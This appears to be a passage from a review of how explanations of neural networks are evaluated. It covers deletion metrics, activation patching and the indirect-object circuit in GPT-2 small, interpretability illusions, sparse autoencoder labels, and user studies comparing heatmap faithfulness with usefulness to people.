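Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the metrics being based on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. They divide eight metrics into three groups. Deletion and comprehensiveness test whether the output depends on the highlighted parts. Insertion and sufficiency test whether those parts are enough to support the output. The third group tests whether the sizes of an explanation's scores match the changes in the output. For example, if a heatmap gives the snow a score of 0.5, removing the snow should lower the output by 0.5. Infidelity, a common metric of this kind, averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes.

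On this view, the right metric depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin's team discusses American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose an applicant has both missed payments and high debts, and either would be enough for a rejection. "Missed payments" is a sufficient reason, but it fails comprehensiveness because the lender's model would still reject the applicant without them. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to hear about both. This view seems right for redundant reasons, but it doesn't justify disagreements between metrics that come from the filler or the shape of the deleted region, which have nothing to do with the content of the explanation.

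### What the reader sees

If heatmap A beats both heatmap B and random order with several different fillers, that is good evidence that the classifier's output for this photograph depends more on the snow than on the husky's face, and a researcher could reasonably reject B. But the test, like the heatmap, covers only places in the image, so removing the snow doesn't show whether the classifier responds to its colour, texture or position.

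A deletion score also depends only on the order of the regions, while the colours readers see show the sizes of the scores. Suppose one heatmap gives the snow, face, body and trees scores of 0.50, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and another gives them 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27. Both have the same order as heatmap A, so both get an area of 0.35. But a reader would take the first to mean that the snow was decisive and the second to mean that all four regions counted about equally. The two heatmaps would have different infidelity scores.

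Samek and colleagues thought a good heatmap should also be simple, and they measured simplicity separately by comparing the file sizes of compressed heatmaps. File size is only a proxy for how easy a heatmap is to read. Madsen and colleagues recommend combining tests against the model with tests on people. Only experiments that apply both to the same explanations can show whether deletion scores predict how well people perform.

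## Activation patching and other causal interventions

Deletion tests can show that a classifier depends on the snow, but not which parts of the network respond to it. To find those parts, researchers change activations inside the network and observe the output. Most of this work is on language models, and much of it uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

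### Copying one activation

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next word. The metric here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive when the model gives "Mary" the higher probability.

Most of these studies use GPT-2 small, a transformer network that processes text in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP block, which works on each word position separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual three-run test of a single component.

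1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the activation of one head.
2. Run the model on an altered sentence, in which the second "John" becomes "Mary". The next word should now be "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite that head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.

The result is the share of the original behaviour that comes back:

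recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Suppose the difference between the two names is 4 on the original sentence, −4 on the altered one and 1 after patching. Recovery is then (1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 5/8, so patching this one activation moved the output five-eighths of the way back to "Mary". Repeating the test for every head maps where the relevant information travels.

A patch can score well by damaging the model's ability to tell the names apart. If the model lost that ability entirely, the logit difference would be about 0 and recovery would be 4/8, not far below the 5/8 above. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore suggest also checking each name's logit separately. They still prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary", because a component that adds 2 to the "Mary" logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage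 point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute.

The altered sentence determines what the test can find. Both sentences above are in English, mention two people and need a name at the end, so a head that responds only to those shared features has the same activation in both, and patching it has no effect. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Replacing the second sentence with an Italian translation of the first would instead find components that handle the language.

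### Whether a component suffices or is needed

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction. Putting an original activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting an altered activation into the original run tests whether the component is needed to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give opposite answers, using one imaginary circuit whose output requires both component A and component B and another in which either is enough.

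| Patch to A alone | Both A and B required | Either A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation into altered run | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Altered activation into original run | Behaviour breaks | No change |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could wrongly dismiss A in one of the circuits.

Sufficiency is also easy to over-interpret. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's saved activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's copying. The neuron is therefore sufficient in this test, although it performs only the last step of the computation.

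### The circuit for Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper traces the circuit backwards from GPT-2 small's output using path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections unchanged. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

Three of the classes are central to the explanation. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two other classes detect the repetition by a different route, one class makes the right answer less likely, and the last class is backup name movers, which normally do something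 else.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off every attention head outside it by mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many sentences. They averaged over sentences with three different names, as in "Alice and Bob… Charlie". Averaging over the task's ordinary sentences would have kept too much information, because they all repeat a name.

They checked three properties. Let F be the average difference between the logits for the right and wrong names, M the whole model and C the circuit.

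- *Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46 and the whole model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same set of heads K, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original score.
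- *Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least once some of the others are gone. Each head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original.

The completeness result, which the paper reports openly, is a serious failure because it means the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. This was probably partly because it left out the opposing heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of a model's performance if it includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones.

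The backup heads also make the "needed" test unreliable. When Wang's team switched off all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because the backups took over. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the name movers hardly mattered.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

The faithfulness test shows that the heads in the circuit can together nearly reproduce the behaviour, but it doesn't test the claims about what each head contributes. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests those claims by also replacing activations inside the circuit. The researcher states what information each component carries, then replaces its activation with one from another input that agrees on that information. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist.

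If the duplicate-token heads carry only the position of the repeated name, their activations from "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob handed a flower to" should work just as well in the sentence about Mary and John, because the second name is the repeated one in both. Wang's team used the same logic in a patching experiment. When they altered the position signal from the heads that detect repetition, the model's score fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the position, it fell less than 8 per cent as much. This is good evidence that these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

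An interchange intervention tests whether a small algorithm describes what a network computes. The researcher replaces an intermediate value in both the network and the algorithm with the corresponding value from another input, then checks whether their outputs still match. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) illustrates this with addition, where the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the algorithm computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it gets 32. The researcher then runs the language model on 17 + 25, replaces the part of its activation thought to hold the carry with the same part from its run on 30 + 47, and checks whether it also answers 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs agree. Some papers use "interchange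 intervention" for any activation patching.

MIB is a benchmark that scores methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables such as the carry. Even in the best layer, the best method matched the carry algorithm on only 65 per cent of swaps in Llama 3.1 8B and 44 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. On easy school-science questions, the best methods located the position of the correct option with 84 and 88 per cent accuracy. The carry results only partly support the idea that the models add by the schoolbook method. The models may add in some other way, or the carry may be somewhere the methods didn't look.

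For circuits, Mueller and colleagues use a score much like recovery:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

Each term is a difference between logits, and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. The team builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. One summary is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuits contain components that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower when the circuits behave like the model, including its mistakes, and 0 is perfect. On this second measure, for GPT-2 small on the name task, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 or 0.03, so the benchmark clearly separates good methods from random selection.

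The team also trained a model to contain a known circuit so that they could check methods against it. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. Patching every connection exactly, which had the best score on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28, while faster approximations scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests connections one at a time although their effects may depend on each other. This is only one artificial model, but a good score on the usual measure evidently doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right circuit in another model.

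### Pathways that the patch switches on

A successful patch can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for subspace patching. Researchers often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers in an activation. Subspace patching changes the activation only along that direction.

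Their toy network copies a number through three hidden units. Its output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3. Units 1 and 3 always equal the input and unit 2 is always 0, so only unit 3 contributes to the output. Suppose a researcher thinks the average of units 1 and 2 represents the number. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces that average with its value from a run on 5, leaving the difference between the two units unchanged.

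| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch changes the output to 5, as intended, but it does so by activating unit 2, which is 0 on every real input. The patch takes the number from unit 1 and changes the output through unit 2, although neither unit carries the number to the output in a normal run.

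Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Elsewhere in the same circuit, they found a direction that did represent the position and confirmed its role with further experiments, so they don't dismiss subspace patching.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". To test for an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and patch along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they classify the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this check to unit 3, which carries the number. The output is 1.8 when it should be 5, so the check also classifies the correct direction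 as illusory. They also argue that the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the suspicious directions in the MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2 per cent, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

Both objections seem right that the diagnostic is too strict and that the effect in GPT-2 may be smaller than it looked. But neither justifies the patch in the table, because unit 2 is still inactive whenever the network runs without intervention. A researcher who claims that the model *uses* a direction therefore also needs evidence from normal runs, such as evidence that the patched activations resemble ones that real inputs produce.

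### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Patching may not show engineers where to edit a model. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of it to locate facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, in the early and middle MLP layers of a GPT-2 model. They then changed facts by editing the weights, the learned numbers, in such layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of edit also works on weights in layers where patching suggests the fact isn't stored.

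Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. Such an edit can make the model answer "Rome" without changing the mechanism that normally produces "Paris".

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. The result also undermines the practical argument that researchers should locate a fact to know where to edit. Patching may still have located the fact correctly, because the components that carry information in a normal run can differ from those that could override it.

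The location is also less certain than it first appeared. Meng's team disrupted the sentence by adding random noise to the subject's activations, and found a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was no longer prominent. It was two to five times as high under noise.

### Scores that depend on the replacement

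Every intervention has to replace the activation it removes with something, just as a deletion test has to fill in the part of a photograph it removes. The options include zero, an average, random noise and the activation from another sentence. In 2024, Miller and colleagues pointed out how much circuit scores depend on such choices.

The choice between swapping names and adding noise affects which components researchers find. On the name task, Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name and counted how many of the heads in Wang's circuit stood out. Swapping the repeated name revealed one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. Adding noise revealed none of the name movers and one of the duplicate-token heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names because noise may push the model into states that no real sentence produces.

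The choice of replacement activations also affects how circuits score. In MIB, one fast patching method scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small's name task when it found circuits using activations from altered sentences, and 0.29 when it used averages (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also grades circuits using activations from altered sentences. On the model with the known circuit, the same method did slightly better with averages, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 (higher is better). So the match between the method and the test probably explains at least part of the large gap.

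*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Asiaee (2026), argues that researchers should state which inputs and interventions a fidelity score is averaged over, because a different set gives a different quantity. In one example, Asiaee simplified a digit classifier by removing half the units in a layer. The simplified version agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each remaining unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was one in two.

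The paper's main contribution is a way to attach confidence intervals to these scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard margin of error is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of trials and δ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true value. With 2,000 trials and a risk of 5 per cent, the margin is about 0.03. But this holds only if the researcher fixes the number of trials beforehand. In practice people look at results as they arrive and stop when they are satisfied, which makes the ordinary interval too optimistic. A simple interval that allows for repeated checking had a margin of about 0.07 in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2, and one that adapts to how much the scores vary had a margin of about 0.005.

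These intervals address the concern that a reported difference may be due to chance. They can't correct a poor choice of intervention, and Asiaee says that a precise score doesn't establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Many explanations with the same score

In Asiaee's own results, five circuits for the name task, with 3 to 13 heads, all achieved recovery between 0.959 and 0.972. The intervals for the smallest and largest circuits overlap slightly, so the results don't clearly show that the extra ten heads improve recovery.

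The three heads in the smallest circuit are name movers, which come last in Wang's chain. Their saved activations already reflect what the earlier heads computed, like those of the neuron that completed "Nobel Peace Prize". A high recovery score is therefore compatible with almost any account of what happened earlier in the network.

These circuits may be parts of one larger mechanism. The problem is harder when contradictory explanations pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, as did Sutter and colleagues for mappings between a network and an algorithm.

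Researchers rarely expect to find the carry from the addition example in a single unit, so they train a map that extracts it from the whole activation. A flexible enough map could pair the activation for 17 + 25 with the one for 11 + 21, which has no carry and equals 32. "Setting the carry to 0" would then just replace the first activation with the second. The model would answer 32, as the carry hypothesis predicts, whether or not it computes a carry. A different map might fit a different algorithm equally well.

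More flexible maps currently get better scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, methods trained with non-linear functions improved substantially at locating variables. Some of the improvement may be real, since models need not store concepts in the simple form that older methods assume. MIB's private test set would detect a map that had only memorised pairs, but not necessarily one that had learned to do the arithmetic itself. Restricting researchers to simple maps reduces that risk, but they would then miss whatever simple maps can't express.

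Several explanations of the same network can be valid. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, either of which correctly describes it. But people usually present a circuit as *the* mechanism, which requires ruling out alternatives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends showing together that patching restores the behaviour, removing the components destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Wang's completeness search also helps rule out alternatives, because it looks for cases where the circuit and the model behave differently.

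### A component and its label

Patching tests how a component affects the output, but it doesn't test the researcher's label for that component. A head with a recovery of 5/8 would have the same recovery whether the researcher called it a "name mover", a "female-name detector" or "head 9.9".

Wang's team needed separate evidence for the label "name mover". They passed various names through the heads' copying mechanism and checked whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95 per cent of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They had less evidence for the label "duplicate-token head", and listed several checks they had no time to do. The circuit also contains induction heads, which earlier work had named for continuing repeated sequences. In this circuit they help signal where the repeated name is, so a label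 that fits a head in one task can mislead in another.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions come closer to testing labels because they test what information a component carries. But they can't distinguish two labels that give the same predictions on every test input. In Wang's ordinary sentences, the repeated name is always the giver's, so "avoids the repeated name" and "avoids the giver" can't be told apart. New sentences can separate them. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, both names were repeated but John was still the only giver. The model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase. These results favour "avoids the repeated name". Wang's team admits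 that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, but the label did at least lead to a prediction that could have failed.

Labels are a bigger problem for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a set of thousands. Researchers often choose and name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the choice of texts can change the name. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the texts that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest conflicting interpretations in different datasets.

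Knowing when a feature is active may be little help in predicting how it affects the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe an example in which Gemma 2 9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that selects features by how closely they track the answer ranked one feature first, but switching it off barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and autoencoders. Predictions based on correlation got the direction of a feature's effect right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, while those based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an activation, were right in 91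 to 97 per cent.

A feature labelled "Turkish" might be active whenever Turkish comes up yet have no influence on the model's answer, or even make that answer less likely. The label can accurately describe what activates the feature and still be false as an explanation of why the model answered as it did.

### Patching and written explanations

Two recent studies try to connect patching with explanations in ordinary language. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) use it in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* to check the reasons a language model gives for its answers. They patch the model at each word and layer to map which activations influence the answer, then do the same for the explanation. Their score is the similarity between the two maps. A score of 100 would mean that the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations in the same proportions.

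The study tested six versions of Gemma 2 on three sets of reasoning questions. Scores ranged from −6 to 51, and models trained to follow instructions scored higher than the corresponding versions without that training in all nine comparisons. However, only the prompts for the versions without that training included worked examples, which could account for some of the difference.

The score also doesn't account for the explanation's content. Suppose GPT-2 could explain its answer to the sentence about Mary and John. "Mary, because John's name is repeated" and "Mary, because she is named first" might both depend on the two names in the same layers, and so get similar scores, although only the first matches Wang's circuit. A high score is evidence that the answer and the explanation have a common origin, but not that the explanation is true.

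Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, starts with the patching results and generates the explanation from them. Mahale selected the six heads with the largest effects on the name task in GPT-2 small, then had a language model describe them in sentences. One sentence attributes the answer "Mary" to a head that gives 66.5 per cent of its attention to Mary and 7 per cent to John.

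The test results are weaker than the title suggests. Switching off the six heads reduced the difference between the names by only 22 per cent, while switching off six random heads reduced it by 28.8 per cent. On a combined measure of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the chosen heads scored 36.0 and the random ones 35.6. Backup heads may explain why switching off the chosen heads has so little effect, but not why random heads score about as well. Mahale also reports a sufficiency of 100 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that the six heads account for 61.4 per cent of the difference between the names.

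The sentences scored 99 per cent for quality, compared with 60 per cent for sentences made from a fixed template. But the quality score only measures whether a sentence mentions specific heads, attention percentages, the prediction and both names. A sentence that named the right heads but misdescribed what they do could get full marks. Mahale lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, so nobody knows whether reading these sentences helps people predict GPT-2's next answer.

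## Studies that tested the same explanations both ways

A few research groups have measured how faithful explanations are to the model and also tested the same explanations on people. Their studies can show whether a faithfulness score predicts how much an explanation helps people. In the largest, Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test six heatmap methods on three tasks.

### Six heatmap methods and three tasks

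Saliency, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients score each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it. SmoothGrad averages these scores over noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers, which divides the image coarsely, so its heatmaps are broad blobs.

One task used a classifier like Ribeiro and colleagues' snow classifier, with the same kind of network and similar photographs of huskies and wolves. Another used a network that sorts leaves into two plant families. Colin and colleagues chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf outline, so participants had to notice finer details such as veins and edges. The last task used a standard network trained on ImageNet, which often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the network misclassified half of the photographs,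 so people could not do well just by recognising the animal.

Participants took a forward simulation test in three rounds. In each round they studied five photographs with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new ones. While studying, most groups saw heatmaps from one of the six methods, one group saw no heatmaps, and one saw a control explanation. Nobody saw heatmaps while making predictions, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answers. Each person belonged to only one group, so practice can't explain the differences between groups, though it might in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

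Colin and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness as a ratio:

utility = accuracy of people who learned with the explanation / accuracy of people who learned without it

In the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of outputs, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had studied no heatmaps. The utility score is the ratio of the two, 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34, and a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. The table combines all three rounds, and Grad-CAM's combined score on this task is also 1.34.

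| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped with foxes. Each group had only about 30 people, so chance could easily move a score by 0.1 in either direction, and the study could have missed a small benefit.

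The ratio is also hard to compare between tasks because its maximum depends on how well people do without help. In the last round with leaves, people without heatmaps already predicted 78.6 per cent of outputs, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.27. With huskies and wolves, the limit was 1.59.

Colin and colleagues showed some people a control explanation, which the original husky experiment lacked. It was a map of the parts of the photograph that naturally catch the eye, computed without the classifier. People who saw it did slightly worse than people with no heatmap on two tasks and slightly better on the third. Differences this small could be chance, so they are weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control is better evidence that when heatmaps help, it isn't merely because they make people look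 harder.

The experiment doesn't rule out that a fake heatmap could be useful by chance. The fakes highlighted whatever was most eye-catching, which in a photograph of a husky is probably the husky, so participants never saw a fake that always highlighted the background. High utility doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful, even in an experiment this careful.

### Deletion scores and utility

Colin and colleagues also gave each method a deletion score on each task, based on how far the model's output fell as the highest-ranked pixels were removed. Utility was only weakly, and possibly negatively, related to these scores. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The scores also didn't explain why heatmaps failed with foxes. Colin and colleagues find this alarming because developers of heatmap methods use such scores to decide whether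 a new method is an improvement.

The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the comparison is between methods and there were only six. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate positive relation. The fox results add little because no method was useful there. The participants were also laypeople choosing between two classes, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

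The choice of metric may matter even more. In the ranking of seven methods on ImageNet photographs, sharp pixel-level heatmaps did best on deletion and broad patches did best on insertion. Grad-CAM and Occlusion, the two most useful methods for huskies and wolves, both highlight broad areas, which are probably easier to read. They may have scored poorly on deletion because of this format, and insertion scores might have correlated positively with utility. This explanation is less likely for leaves, where pixel-level methods were among the most useful. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), cites a deliberately wrong heatmap, Fake-CAM, that scored higher than leading methods on existing metrics.

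If a false heatmap can get a top faithfulness score, a poor match between these scores and usefulness is partly a problem with the scores. Colin and colleagues' result is a good reason not to choose a heatmap for users by its deletion score alone, but it is much weaker evidence that faithfulness itself makes no difference to users.

### Where the model looks and what it finds there

Colin and colleagues looked for other reasons why heatmaps help with some tasks and not others. One possibility was that some heatmaps are too complex. They measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file, as Samek and colleagues had done. For huskies and wolves, simpler heatmaps were more useful. The results for leaves were inconclusive, and the heatmaps for foxes were no more complex than the others.

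Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows people *where* to look but not *what* matters there. If the classifier responds to snow, highlighting the snow is usually enough, because people can see what is different about it. But if it tells two foxes apart by their ears, highlighting the ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their length, width or shape.

To test this, they compared the highlighted regions in the two classes with software that approximates how people judge visual similarity. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were. For foxes, the regions looked very similar whichever method had produced the heatmaps.

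The idea is plausible, but Colin and colleagues examined it on only three tasks, after they knew which one had failed. The foxes also differed in other ways. People without heatmaps predicted only about 60 per cent of the outputs in that task, and the network's mistakes may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 examples. Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves supports the idea better, because many people failed to work out the pattern even with correct highlights.

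A more direct test would add the missing information to a heatmap and measure whether people predict the model better. *ConEx* (2026) explains images with heatmaps of separate concepts, and reports both faithfulness scores and a study with 58 people. Participants saw a concept highlighted in one photograph and chose the best match from five candidates. This measures whether people can recognise the concept, which they must do before they can use it to predict the model, but not whether it improves their predictions.

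### Heatmaps compared with similar photographs

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested decisions instead of predictions. The study showed 320 laypeople a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's score. Others saw a control heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. Another group saw three similar training photographs from the class the classifier had chosen, instead of a heatmap.

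The classifier labeled a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
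| Prominent object (control) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the control. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the label and confidence alone. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog without picking out any particular feature, much like the heatmaps of foxes.

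The heatmaps appear more helpful if the adversarial photographs are left out and the others are weighted by how common each kind is. On ImageNet, people then scored 84.8 per cent with only the label and confidence, and 88.8 per cent with the best heatmap. But people also scored higher with the control heatmap than with the label and confidence alone, so a large part of this benefit must have come from something other than information about the classifier.

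Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that measure whether a heatmap falls inside a box a person drew around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset.

These scores are closer to a measure of plausibility and don't measure faithfulness, although other papers sometimes cite this result as evidence about faithfulness metrics. A faithful heatmap of the snow classifier would score badly because it would miss the dog. The study therefore suggests that putting the highlight where people expect it does little to improve their decisions. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each photograph, and as few as two people may have judged a given photograph with a given heatmap. With so few answers,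 even a strong relationship would look weak.

They also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw similar photographs were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The groups are tiny, but expertise didn't obviously make the heatmaps effective.

### People and a model looking at the same pixels

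Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, tested 62 people and a model on the same ten photographs of happy or angry faces. They showed only the pixels that a heatmap method ranked highest in explaining the model, starting with 5 per cent of the picture and increasing to 60 per cent. At each stage, both the people and the model had to recognise the emotion.

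People did best with pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, then with LRP, and worst with a plain gradient. The differences were clearest when about 15 per cent of the picture was visible. The model's results gave no stable ranking of the methods, and it sometimes did best with the plain gradient.

Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic metrics don't represent what matters to people. That may be true, but their participants were using the explanations to recognise faces, not to understand the model. A method that traced the outline of a smile would help them whether or not the model had used the smile. The model had to classify mostly blank photographs unlike ordinary pictures of faces, a problem other deletion tests share. The two rankings could therefore differ even if both tests worked as intended.

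### Experiments that vary faithfulness directly

Published heatmap methods differ in sharpness, neatness and other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Researchers can do that by making explanations that differ in faithfulness but are otherwise similar. Baer and colleagues did this with their curves, and people predicted the simulated AI much better with correct heatmaps than with poor ones.

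In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), participants solved puzzles about the health of imaginary aliens using explanations designed to have different properties. They rated the faithful explanations the most accurate. These ratings are weaker evidence than Baer's predictions, but they suggest that people can notice when an explanation poorly matches what it explains.

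These experiments contradict the idea that faithfulness is irrelevant to users, but they don't contradict Colin and colleagues' data. Large differences in faithfulness probably matter. The smaller differences between popular heatmap methods may be hard to detect with deletion scores, or may matter less than how easy the heatmap is to read.

### Showing users a chatbot's activations

The same question arises when researchers show people a model's internal workings. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design an emotional support chatbot. Participants wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. About half then saw a chart of the traits their prompt was predicted to produce, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear).

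The predictions came from the chatbot's activations. For empathy, the researchers had the model answer the same questions when instructed to be compassionate and when instructed to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that should correspond to empathy. A prompt's trait score depends on how far the activation at the end of the prompt points in that direction.

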